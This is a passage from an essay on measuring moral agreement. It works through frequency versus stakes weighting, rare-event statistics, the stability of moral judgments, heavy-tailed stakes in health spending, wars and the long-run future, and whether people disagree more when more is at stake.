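A more general formula covers lists on which agreement and stakes take many different values. Let *a* be the pairwise agreement on an occurrence and *s* its stakes. The frequency-weighted score is the mean of *a* over all occurrences. The stakes-weighted score is the mean of *a* × *s* divided by the mean of *s*. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so

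mean(*a* × *s*) = mean(*a*) × mean(*s*) + cov(*a*, *s*)

Dividing both sides by mean(*s*) and subtracting the frequency-weighted score gives

stakes score − frequency score = cov(*a*, *s*) / mean(*s*)

A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so the gap can also be written as

correlation × standard deviation of *a* × (standard deviation of *s* / mean of *s*)

The last factor is the *coefficient of variation* of the stakes, which measures how unequal they are relative to their average. In the example, the correlation is −1, the standard deviation of agreement is 0.0158 and the coefficient of variation is about 28.7. Their product is −0.454, which is 0.545 minus 0.9995.

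The two scores can therefore differ widely only if stakes are very unequal and agreement tends to be lower where stakes are higher. The stakes must be very unequal because agreement hardly varies when there is agreement on nearly every occurrence. If the standard deviation of the stakes were only as large as their mean, the two scores in the example could differ by at most 0.016.

Unequal stakes alone are not enough to separate the two scores widely. Suppose that another one in 1,000 occurrences also has stakes of 10,000 but that everyone agrees about it, as people might about whether to leave an injured child by the road. The correlation then weakens to −0.71, the coefficient of variation falls to 21.3, and the stakes-weighted score rises from 0.545 to 0.76. If the contested choices had lower stakes than the rest, the correlation would be positive and the stakes-weighted score would be higher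 than the frequency-weighted score, but by at most 0.0005, because the frequency-weighted score is already 0.9995. When people agree about almost everything they commonly face, weighting by stakes can therefore lower the score much more than it can raise it.

The same identity explains how the score changes from uniform to frequency weighting, with frequency replacing stakes and the average taken over kinds of situation. On the ten-kind list, the score rises from 0.90 to 0.9995 because the agreement is on the common kinds.

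### When a sample contains no contested choices

A researcher usually has to estimate *p* from a sample. Suppose she samples 3,000 independent occurrences and finds none on which people are divided. The probability of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. By the usual 95% standard, the sample therefore rules out shares above 0.1% but not smaller ones. Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the *rule of three*: if something hasn't happened in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*.

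The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications. He applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series.

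If at most 0.1% of choices are contested, the frequency-weighted score must be at least 0.9995, even if verdicts on those choices split evenly. But if contested choices have 10,000 times the stakes of agreed ones, the stakes-weighted score could be anywhere from 0.545 to 1. Larger samples narrow this range only slowly. Hofmann and colleagues collected 13,240 responses in their experience-sampling study, more than four times as many. If none of those responses had mentioned a particular kind of choice, that kind could still make up 0.02% of occurrences. With stakes 10,000 times the average of the rest, it would account for about 69% of the value.

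The upper limit is higher when the occurrences are not independent. Suppose 3,000 occurrences come from 100 people who each report 30. Someone whose mother is dying may report several hard choices while most people report none. If occurrences from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the sample contains about as much information as 770 independent occurrences, so the upper limit is nearly 0.4%.

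An upper limit can also be far above a reasonable estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical scans that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, 12 times the known risk of the old agent. But someone who began by expecting the two agents to be about equally risky, and was 95% sure that the new one's risk was below 0.75%, should now estimate that risk at 0.022%.

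This estimate depends on what the person believed beforehand, and no starting point is neutral. Suppose the researcher with 3,000 agreed occurrences starts by treating every contested share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and again takes *r* to be 10,000. She should then expect contested choices to carry about 63% of the value. If she starts instead from the Jeffreys prior, another standard assumption, which puts more probability near 0 and 100%, the figure is about 43%. Both assumptions are unrealistic because they give even odds, before she sees the sample, that most choices are contested. She would do better to start from what she already knows, such as how often hospitals record disputes over a patient's treatment.

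Choosing the upper limit out of caution can also backfire. Winkler and colleagues describe the case of Smith's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's limit as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate. The seemingly cautious figure made the danger to her look smaller. Likewise, assuming the highest possible contested share guards against overstating agreement but risks overstating division.

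The girl's case also shows how much rare errors matter in a search for something rare. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, calculated that a positive result would always be right if the test gave no false positives, but would be right only 4.9% of the time if it gave one in 13,000. Missing a tenth of the real cases as well would lower this only to 4.5%.

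Sorting occurrences into agreed and contested has the same weakness. If one occurrence in 1,000 is truly contested, and coders wrongly label one agreed occurrence in 1,000 as contested, the measured contested share doubles and half the "contested" labels are wrong. With *r* at 1,000, the apparent contested share of the value rises from 50% to 67%. If the coders instead miss a tenth of the contested occurrences, that share falls only to 47%.

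### How many occurrences decide the score

Even when a random sample does include contested choices, a few of them decide the stakes-weighted score. Suppose 10,000 occurrences include ten with a weight of 10,000, and the rest have a weight of 1. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the *effective sample size* is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For this sample, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 12, so the weighted average is roughly as precise as a plain average of 12 occurrences. The formula can also be written as *n* / (1 + *c*²), where *c* is the coefficient of variation of the weights. Here *c* is 28.7, the same factor that allowed the scores to differ so much. The more unequal the stakes are, the further apart the scores can be and the less precisely a random sample can measure the gap. An effective sample of 1,000 would require more than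 800,000 occurrences.

Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to what the researcher is measuring, so it gives only a rough estimate of the error here. If people split evenly on every grave choice, ten such choices would be enough to put the score near 0.55. But suppose people agree completely on half of the grave choices and split evenly on the other half. A sample with ten grave choices could easily include three that divide people, which would give a score of 0.86, or seven, which would give 0.68.

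Smaller samples can be badly misleading. In the original example, a random sample of 1,000 occurrences contains one contested choice on average, but 37% of such samples contain none. Samples with none would give a stakes-weighted score of exactly 1, while all the others would give 0.545 or less. A researcher with one sample would not know which kind she had.

### Sampling grave choices on purpose

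A better method is *stratified sampling*, in which the researcher divides occurrences into groups and samples each group separately. She can't group them by whether they are contested, because that is what she wants to find out, but she can often tell which choices are grave on a given view. Suppose grave choices make up 0.1% of occurrences and have 10,000 times the stakes of ordinary ones. If she samples 500 of each, she can calculate both scores from the same interviews:

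frequency score = 0.999 × ordinary agreement + 0.001 × grave agreement

stakes score = 0.091 × ordinary agreement + 0.909 × grave agreement

Without these weights, grave choices would count for half of the average, as though half of life's choices were grave. If agreement were 1 on ordinary choices and 0.5 on grave ones, the average would be 0.75, which is neither of the scores she wants.

If agreement varies equally within the two groups, dividing a sample of 1,000 in proportion to value, with about 909 grave choices and 91 ordinary ones, gives the most precise estimate of the stakes-weighted score. With a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group, the standard error is 0.006. An even division raises it only to 0.008. A random sample of the same size that happened to include one grave choice would have a standard error of about 0.18.

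She can estimate average agreement by having two randomly chosen people judge each occurrence, since the share of pairs who give the same verdict is an estimate of it. Using only two people adds random variation, which she can offset by including more occurrences. But classifying a particular choice as contested takes far more than two verdicts.

If she has an estimate of the stakes of every occurrence, she can also draw occurrences with probability proportional to those estimates. A plain average of agreement over the draws then estimates the stakes-weighted score, because higher-stakes occurrences are already more likely to be drawn.

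These methods require knowing how likely each occurrence was to enter the sample. A hospital can count how often its doctors ask families about taking a patient off a ventilator, so a researcher who interviews some of those families can weight their answers correctly. Nobody knows how likely a given conflict was to become a post on "Am I the Asshole?", so those posts can't be weighted this way. Weighting also can't account for choices that had no chance of being in the sample. Records of grave choices come mostly from institutions such as hospitals and courts, so a family's private decision to stop caring for an elderly relative at home might never appear in them.

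### Errors in the stakes

The stakes are also estimates, and errors in them can matter more than sampling error. If a researcher knows only that *r* is between 100 and 10,000, the contested share of the value could be anywhere from 9% to 91%, even if she knows *p* exactly.

Random errors in estimating individual stakes leave the gap between the two scores about right in a large sample. Suppose each estimate is the true stakes multiplied by a random factor that averages 1 and is unrelated to agreement. The estimates are then more unequal than the true stakes, which raises the coefficient of variation, but they are also less closely correlated with agreement, and the two effects cancel in the covariance formula. In a small sample, the errors make the gap less precise because more unequal weights reduce the effective sample size.

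Errors in estimating stakes do bias the result if they are related to agreement. For example, a researcher might overestimate the stakes of a choice because people argue about it. If contested choices accounted for 50% of the total value at stake and she doubled the stakes of each one, she would calculate their share as 67%. To avoid this, she could have one group estimate the stakes without telling them how divided opinion is, and ask another group for verdicts.

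The contested share also depends on how she combines estimates. Suppose two equally reliable experts estimate *r* at 100 and 10,000. Averaging their estimates gives 5,050 and a contested share of 83%, but calculating the share from each estimate and then averaging the shares gives 50%. The first figure comes from comparing expected values, as stakes weighting does when the outcome of a choice is uncertain. The second is the best guess at the true share if one of the experts is right. She should state which figure she is reporting.

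### People who change their answers

A survey records people's answers on one occasion, and they may answer differently on another. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers varied the order of the patients and of their features between sessions to make the repeats harder to notice.

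They defined a person's stability on a pair as the share of occasions on which she chose the patient she chose more often. It therefore can't be below 50%. The averages were:

| Repeated pairs | Study One (19 people) | Study Two (52 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Three designed to be uncontroversial | 99.0–99.5% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Three designed to be controversial | 89.7–95.3% | 85.8–87.9% |

Most of the "controversial" pairs in Study One were less divisive than planned. Only one of the three counted as controversial under a cut-off of 75% choosing the same patient, and it had the lowest stability.

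An even split in a survey can mean that people belong to two opposed camps, or that everyone is undecided and answers roughly at random. Asking each person the same question repeatedly helps to distinguish the two. On one pair in Study Two, 52.9% of all answers favoured the first patient, so two random people would agree about half the time. Average stability was 86.4%, compared with the roughly 59% expected if everyone had tossed a coin on each of 20 presentations. I estimate from the reported averages and spread that a participant's answers on two occasions matched about 80% of the time, so most of the division on this pair was between people.

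Over a wider range of pairs, the difference between self-agreement and agreement with others was smaller. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then used the models to predict choices for all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, and models of different people did so for about 74%. Part of the disagreement within a person came from the method, since models fitted to a perfectly consistent rule agreed only 88% of the time.

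Even a little instability can greatly distort a score close to 1. Suppose everyone has a settled verdict but gives the opposite answer with probability *e*, independently each time. The majority's lead over an even split shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, and since pairwise agreement depends on the square of that lead,

measured agreement − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)² × (true agreement − ½)

If *e* is 1%, about what the uncontroversial kidney pairs suggest, two people who agree completely will have a measured score of 0.98. The frequency-weighted score in the example falls from 0.9995 to 0.98, so people appear to disagree 40 times as often as they do. Over 100,000 choices a year, the predicted number of disagreements between two people would be about 2,000 instead of 50. The stakes-weighted score hardly changes, falling from 0.545 to 0.544, because most of its weight is on evenly split choices, where random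 reversals create agreement about as often as they remove it.

A researcher can correct for this by asking the same people twice. If *R* is the share of people whose verdict differs between the two occasions, (1 − 2*e*)² equals 1 − 2*R*, so she can divide the measured agreement above one half by 1 − 2*R*. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), 288 people judged six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and did so again about a week later. On average, 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other. With that value of *R*, a measured split of 80 to 20 would correspond to settled verdicts of about 85 to 15.

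The correction makes sense only if the changes are slips rather than changes of mind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same people a third time and found that those who had changed once were more likely to change again, which suggests that few had settled on a new view. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, are more doubtful that instability is just noise. They asked 404 people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, over three to five sessions, and on average people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time. Changes were more common on pairs that were hard for that person, and among people whose choices seemed to depend on more features. Slips could also produce this pattern, since a passing mood is more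 likely to change a close decision than an easy one. Their evidence that some people came to rely on fewer features over time is a stronger reason to doubt that the changes are just noise, though they note that this shift could reflect either tiredness or a clearer view of what matters.

Some people who change their answers may think both options are equally good. Boerstler and colleagues raise this possibility, and their participants had to choose one patient or the other. For such people the correction would be wrong, because they have no settled verdict to recover. But indifference probably doesn't explain all the changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's seven-point scale had a midpoint for people who favoured neither answer, and those who reversed their verdict moved an average of 3.6 points across it.

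## Whether a small share of choices carries most of the moral value

Stakes weighting can greatly reduce a score near 1 only if stakes are very unequal. In the earlier example, one choice in 1,000 carried 91% of the value. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when a few very large values make up much of the total, as with personal wealth. Height is not heavy-tailed, since the tallest 1% of adults account for barely more than 1% of all adults' combined height.

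Researchers have found heavy tails in how much good different uses of money do and in how many people different wars and disasters kill. Neither result measures how stakes vary across choices. A lot is at stake in a choice when one option is much better than the other. But if everybody faced the same two options, all their choices would have equal stakes, however far apart the options were.

### What a health budget can buy

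Toby Ord's *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013) compares 108 health interventions in poor countries, using estimates from the 2006 report *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*. It measures benefit by the number of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) each intervention prevents. DALYs are the years of life lost to a condition plus the years lived with disability, with the latter weighted by severity. For example, ten years of deafness followed by death five years early count as 8.3 DALYs. The interventions prevented between 0.02 and 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. If a donor funded all of them equally, the best 20% would produce 80% of the benefit.

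*How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports similar patterns elsewhere. The last column below is the average advantage of the top 2.5% multiplied by 2.5%.

| Data | Top 2.5% compared with the median | Top 2.5% compared with the mean | Share of the benefit under equal funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries, 2006 report | 52 times | 11 times | 28% |
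| Health in poor countries, later edition | 38 times | 10 times | 25% |
| Public health in the UK | 120 times | 15 times | 38% |
| US social policies with a positive effect | 68 times | 16 times | 40% |
| Education in poorer countries | 220 times | 20 times | 50% |
| Cutting greenhouse gases | 18 times | 8 times | 20% |

The pattern is not universal. Among education strategies in UK schools, the top 2.5% were only 2.2 times as cost-effective as the mean.

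These figures all compare options within a single choice about how to spend a given budget. If a health ministry with $1 million could pick either the best or the worst intervention on Ord's list, 300,000 DALYs would be at stake. A thousand ministries with the same budget and list would all face equal stakes, even though the best option is 15,000 times as good as the worst.

Differences between options make some choices matter more than others when people's budgets or circumstances differ. A donor choosing from Ord's list with $100 has only 30 DALYs at stake. The malaria death rate in Burkina Faso is about 50 times India's, according to 80,000 Hours, so the decision to hand out a bednet matters far more there. People also choose from different sets of options. Suppose 39 interventions are equally good and a fortieth is much better, and each official must choose between two picked at random.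 Only 39 of the 780 possible pairs include the better one, so the official's decision makes a difference in only 5% of the choices.

### Errors at the top of the list

An intervention can rank at the top of a list because it is good or because someone overestimated it, so estimates exaggerate how much interventions differ. *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes an extreme case. The 2006 DCP2 report estimated that treating intestinal worms cost $3.41 per DALY prevented, which made it one of the most cost-effective interventions. GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet and found five errors. For instance, someone had swapped two disability weights, so a loss of 5 to 10 IQ points counted as nearly half as bad as death. Correcting the errors raised the estimate to $326.43, though GiveWell's own best estimate was $30 to $80.

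Ord responds to worries about noise by noting that even if the best interventions were a tenth as good as they seem and the worst were ten times better, there would still be a 150-fold difference between them. This gives donors a good reason to compare interventions, but it is weaker evidence about how much of the total benefit comes from the top few.

*Charity cost effectiveness really does follow a power law* addresses the shape of the whole distribution. Under a *power law*, the fraction of values above *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*^α, so a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the largest fraction *t* of the values makes up this share of the total:

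share = *t*^(1 − 1/α)

The 93 interventions in the later edition of the health report fit a power law with α = 1.11, which would mean that the top 1% of interventions provide 63% of the benefit. Simulations showed how errors in the estimates lower the measured α. If estimates are typically off by 50%, the true α is nearer 1.15, and the top 1% provide 55% of the benefit. If they are typically off by 100%, the true α is about 1.8, and the top 1% provide 13%.

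A log-normal distribution, which has a thinner tail than the power law, also fits the 93 figures well, and the sample is too small to show which is right. Under a power law with α = 1.11, the top 2.5% of interventions should account for 69% of the benefit, but in the data they account for 25%. In a sample of 93 from that power law, their share would usually be about a quarter because the largest values are too rare to turn up, so the 69% figure depends on interventions that nobody has observed.

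After allowing for errors, 80,000 Hours guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions in a field are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean. If all interventions received equal funding, that top 2.5% would provide 7.5% to 25% of the benefit. The estimate for bednets, which still rank among the best interventions, fell from 90 DALYs per $1,000 in the 2006 report to about 6 on GiveWell's 2022 figures. Including research and lobbying, whose effects are hard to measure in advance, might widen the spread again, but there is little data on how much.

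### Deaths in wars and disasters

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Their middle estimates include 4,100 deaths for the Sicilian Vespers, a medieval revolt and the war that followed, and 73 million for the Second World War. The distribution of deaths has such a heavy tail that the average per conflict appears infinite unless the calculation limits a war's deaths to the world's population.

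Past wars are a small sample that doesn't include the worst possible wars, so their average toll understates the expected toll of a war. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true mean is at least 1.5 times the sample mean. They repeated the analysis with death tolls drawn at random between historians' lowest and highest estimates, and the shape of the distribution's tail hardly changed.

*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives exponents of roughly 1.5 to 1.6 for conflicts and 1.48 for disasters of all kinds, including earthquakes and epidemics. These exponents equal α as defined above plus 1, so α is roughly 0.5 to 0.6. When α is below 1, how concentrated the total is depends largely on the size of the largest possible event. With α = 0.6 and a minimum of 3,000 deaths per war, the deadliest 1% of wars would account for about 70% of war deaths if no war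 could kill more than 100 million people, and for 94% if a war could kill all 7.2 billion people alive in 2015.

Data on war deaths compare events rather than options, which is closer to the premise, but each war consists of many choices. Cirillo and Taleb note that historians use names such as the Mongol invasions and the Hundred Years' War for groups of conflicts that never formed a single event. Dividing wars into smaller units thins the tail. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports an exponent of 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars but around 2.5 for individual events within a war, such as attacks. With an exponent of 2.5 (an α of 1.5), the deadliest 1% of events cause only 22% of the deaths.

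Stakes also depend on what people could expect when they chose. 80,000 Hours compares looking back at results to seeing a lottery after the draw. The winnings are extremely unequal, even though every ticket was worth the same beforehand. If leaders can't tell which wars will escalate, decisions to start a war all have similar expected stakes, even if one war kills thousands and another kills millions. These stakes would still be far higher than those of nearly any other decision. The data are therefore better evidence of a large gap between decisions about war and ordinary choices than of large gaps among decisions about war.

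Past wars may also be a poor guide to present ones. In *On the decline of war*, Spagat and van Weezel describe a dispute over whether the smaller wars since 1945 reflect a real change or could have come from the same process as before. They measure deaths per 100,000 people in the world, which suits estimating a random person's chance of dying in a war. The number of deaths is a better measure of stakes, because a death matters just as much when more people are alive.

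### Countless small acts

Brian Hayes writes in *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* that wars cause only about 1% of all deaths, and that preventing drownings and car crashes would save more lives than abolishing war. Many of those accidents result from seemingly minor acts of carelessness. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, whose work is discussed in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), argued that deadly quarrels from homicides to world wars follow common statistical patterns. A list that starts at 3,000 deaths leaves out nearly all of those quarrels.

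By a rough calculation, ordinary moral choices together outweigh war and genocide if each has more than about four and a half minutes of healthy life at stake on average. War and genocide killed an average of 2.3 million people a year in the twentieth century, according to a figure Ord cites. At 30 DALYs per death, the conversion 80,000 Hours uses, this is 69 million years of healthy life. If 8 billion people each make 1,000 choices a year that they experience as moral, as in the invented figures used earlier, there are 8 trillion such choices. Dividing the 69 million years among them gives about four and a half minutes each. Comforting a frightened child may well be worth more than that, but holding a door open is surely worth less.

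Farmed animals are a harder case for the premise. Forethought estimates that tens of billions of them a year live in misery. For people who give this suffering great weight, much of the world's moral value depends on ordinary meals, which are among the most common choices. Attributing the harm to governments' decisions about farming rules would instead concentrate it in very few choices, which would support the premise.

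A large number of acts can be a small share of all choices. Forethought mentions that there are over 70 million abortions a year. Someone who thinks each one ends a life that matters as much as any other will count them all as grave choices, but they make up fewer than one in 100,000 of the 8 trillion.

The objection is hardest to answer when it includes missed opportunities. At 6 DALYs per $1,000, donating $4 instead of buying a coffee could give someone else almost nine days of healthy life. If donating counts as an option, buying the coffee has higher stakes than most lies, and moral value is spread about as widely as people's spending. A researcher could exclude donating because hardly anyone considers it when buying coffee, just as she would exclude poisoning dinner guests. But some moral views hold that people should consider donating, so excluding it is not neutral between moral views.

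### The long-run future

Choices that affect everyone who will ever live could have far higher stakes. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most achievable value lies in a narrow range of possible futures. They assign a value of 0 to human extinction and 1 to a "best feasible future", which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is at least 0.5.

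Their first argument is that value may be a product of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a very low score on any one makes the total value low. A world of happy, free clones might lose most of its value because it lacks diversity. In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The expected average of the factors is 0.5 however many there are, but the expected product of *N* factors is 1/2^*N*. With five factors, the expected value is 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the alternatives scores only 0.034. A future at the 99.99th percentile scores 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures reach half of that.

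Mostly great futures are very rare in this model, and they don't hold most of the expected value. The best 1% of futures account for 12% of it and the best 20% for 74%, which is slightly less concentrated than the benefits on Ord's list. With ten factors, the best 1% account for 32%. The model also assumes that the factors are independent, but a society careful enough to get one right might also get the others right, which would make good futures less rare.

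In their second argument, they examine what different moral views require for a future to count as mostly great. They call a view "fussy" if few futures qualify and "easygoing" if many do.

| View of value | What a mostly great future requires |
|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Using most reachable resources, nearly all for the best purpose |
| Has an upper limit for the universe as a whole | Much the same, because humanity's part is too small for the limit to affect it |
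| Has a low limit for humanity's contribution, with goods and bads counted separately | Almost no bads at all |
| Has a low limit for humanity's contribution, with bads subtracted from goods first | Much less, so many futures qualify |

On the first view, an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. This assumes that adding happy people makes the world better even if nobody already alive benefits, which person-affecting views deny. Unbounded and bounded views differ most clearly on what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia, a future with 100 billion happy and free people alive at any time. In their illustration, it scores 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on a bounded one.

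They reply to those who prefer bounded value that most bounded views are fussy too. On the third view in the table, using one part in 10²² of humanity's resources for bad ends could prevent a mostly great future. The fourth view is easygoing, but they find it implausible because a tiny change can matter too much. On that view, if vast amounts of good and bad exactly cancelled out, adding one flourishing solar system could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

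These are differences in value between outcomes. They would show that a few choices carry most of the value only if a single decision determined which outcome occurs. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest some possible decisions of this kind, including who may claim resources beyond the solar system and what rights to give digital beings. The first settlers might capture nearly all the resources that will ever be available. But if the future depends mainly on what billions of people gradually come to value, the same stakes are spread over a great many choices.

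MacAskill's figures for the overall scale have the same limitation. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the best feasible value, removing the risk of extinction would add 2% of that best feasible value, while making every surviving future ideal would add 72%. These figures measure the full size of each problem, and he is much less sure how much anyone can do about the larger one.

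### Discounting and tiny probabilities

Discounting also reduces the stakes of the long-run future. If each year counts 2% less than the one before, a million years of constant value are worth 50 years at today's rate, a 20,000-fold reduction. Many philosophers object that a person's suffering matters just as much whenever it happens, but this objection doesn't apply to discounting for the chance that no one will be alive then. If humanity faced a constant 0.1% risk of extinction each year, its expected future would be worth about 1,000 years at today's rate, even if every year counted equally.

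A different worry is that very small chances of vast outcomes may not deserve full weight. If there is no upper limit on value, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish what is better from what is right to choose, so someone could accept that ranking and still refuse the gamble. But the distinction doesn't lower the stakes, because stakes measure value.

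Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off would lower the estimated stakes of choices that slightly change the risk of extinction, but the result would depend on how one divides up the choices. Suppose 10,000 officials can each reduce the risk of extinction by one in 10 million. Together they reduce it by one in 1,000, yet a cut-off of one in a million would give each of their choices no weight. It seems better to report the stakes with and without such choices than to use a cut-off, which would hide the disagreement about whether to count them.

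### How much concentration to expect

Present-day choices probably have unequal stakes, because there are heavy tails among options and disasters. But the share of moral value carried by high-stakes choices also depends heavily on the average stakes of ordinary choices, which we can't infer from those tails. Suppose one moral choice in 1,000, or about one a year for each person, has 35 days of healthy life at stake, which is what a $16 donation could buy at GiveWell's rate for bednets. If the other 999 average five minutes each, the rare choices carry 91% of the value. If the others average an hour, the rare ones carry 46%. It is therefore reasonable to think that a small share of present-day choices carries a large part of the value, perhaps half, but the share would be as high as 91% only if everyday conduct mattered very little.

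Counting the long-run future could concentrate moral value in far fewer choices, but only on some moral views. Suppose a government can lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the reduction saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If 10,000 future generations of 7 billion also count, as in Greaves and Ord's example, it saves 70 million. If each everyday moral choice is worth five minutes of life, all such choices in the world in a year are worth about 2.5 million lives. The government's decision is worth 0.3% of that total on the first view and 28 times that total on the second.

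## Whether higher stakes bring more disagreement

Even if a small share of choices carries most of the moral value, stakes weighting lowers the agreement score only if people disagree more about those choices than about the rest. In terms of the covariance identity, agreement has to fall as stakes rise. The best-known moral controversies seem to fit this pattern, since abortion, euthanasia and capital punishment are all matters of life and death.

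But these controversies are a biased sample. People keep arguing about a question only if they disagree about it and think it matters. They soon drop minor disputes, such as Gert's examples of whether it is deceptive to wear a wig or to say “So pleased to see you” without meaning it. So the famous controversies would be about serious matters even if stakes and disagreement were unrelated.

### Four cases

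Both frequent and rare choices can be either agreed or contested.

| | Largely agreed | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Paying for goods in a shop | Eating meat |
| Rare | Averting a nuclear war | Legalising assisted suicide |

People can agree about the decisions that matter most, and averting a nuclear war is the clearest example. Hardly any decision has higher stakes, and nearly everyone wants the same outcome. If a government had to decide once every 50 years whether to start such a war, and 100 million lives depended on each decision, an average of 2 million lives a year would depend on a choice about which nearly everyone agrees.

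People agree more about the goal of avoiding nuclear war than about the means. Some think nuclear weapons prevent war by deterring attacks, while others think they make it more likely. A researcher who lists "starting a nuclear war" will therefore find near-unanimity, and one who lists "keeping nuclear weapons" will find division, although many of the same lives are at stake. Much of that division is probably about facts, such as whether deterrence works.

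Eating meat is one of the most frequent moral choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it repeatedly to illustrate moral disagreement. Yet in a 2025 Pew survey, 96% of Americans said it was acceptable or not a moral issue. *The Scope of Moral Disagreement and the Conciliationist Case for Moral Skepticism* (Boespflug 2025) reports a survey in which most ethicists who took a side said it was wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. The main dispute may therefore be between ethicists and everyone else.

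Whether these cases support the premise also depends on the moral view. The more weight someone gives to animals' suffering, the higher the stakes they see in a contested choice that people make every day. Similarly, someone who thinks each of the world's 70 million abortions a year ends a life as important as any other will see 35 times as much at stake in abortion as in the nuclear decision, while someone who thinks an early fetus has no moral standing will see much less.

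### Familiar choices and extreme ones

The main argument for a link between stakes and disagreement is that moral views agree on familiar choices and diverge on extreme ones. Scott Alexander made this argument in 2018 on his blog Slate Star Codex, starting from a statistical pattern called "the tails come apart". For example, grip strength and arm strength are closely correlated, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip.

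He thinks something similar happens with the concept of happiness. A child learns the word from easy cases, such as when her parents call a millionaire with a loving family happy and a prisoner in chronic pain unhappy. These cases don't settle whether happiness means being satisfied with one's life or often feeling good. Children may therefore learn slightly different concepts, and disagree only in cases like comparing a satisfied Finn who feels few positive emotions with a less satisfied Costa Rican who feels many. Two people could answer 99.9% of questions about happiness the same way and never notice that their concepts differ.

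Alexander suggests that morality works in much the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all condemn stealing from the poor, because they all formed their views around such cases. If they had unlimited power, they would create very different worlds. In his caricature, utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while believers would sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

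People can have different favourites even when little depends on which one they get. Suppose two people rate 1,000 possible futures, their ratings follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The first person's favourite will be, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on her own scale and 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92 above it on the other person's. With a million futures, the figures are 4.86 and 4.38. The two people will often choose differently, but if one chooses, the other still gets, on average, 90% of the improvement over an average future that their own favourite would bring.

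Alexander recognises that his comparison with grip strength has a limit. People with very strong arms still have a good grip, but a believer would consider a universe of drugged rats an abomination, not the second-best outcome. He therefore switches to a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains. Several lines share a track as far as West Oakland and then run to opposite ends of the region, so a passenger's choice of line matters only beyond that station. The examples illustrate the idea, but they don't show how sharply most people's views diverge.

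The argument also concerns unfamiliar choices, which are not always high-stakes. Pulling a drowning child out of a pond is high-stakes but familiar, and people agree about it. Eating one's own dog after a car has killed it has lower stakes, yet it was one of the most divisive scenarios in the Clearer Thinking survey. High stakes and unfamiliarity go together mainly when people gain the power to do something new on a vast scale, such as designing new kinds of minds. Ordinary politics can also divide people. One of Alexander's readers gave the example of a liberal politician who can get money for schools only by giving up funding for abortion.

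### Whether other people's ideal futures would be worthless

In a 2024 essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith applies the argument to differences between people. He starts from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that value is “fragile”, so that a powerful AI with slightly wrong goals would create a future we would consider nearly worthless. Two sets of goals can favour the same options within a limited range of possibilities, but if someone searches far outside that range for the best option by one set, that option may have no value by the other.

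In the example with the two people, the correlation would then be 0.9 among ordinary futures but drop towards zero among extreme ones. If it reached zero, one person's favorite future would be, on average, no better for the other than a future picked at random.

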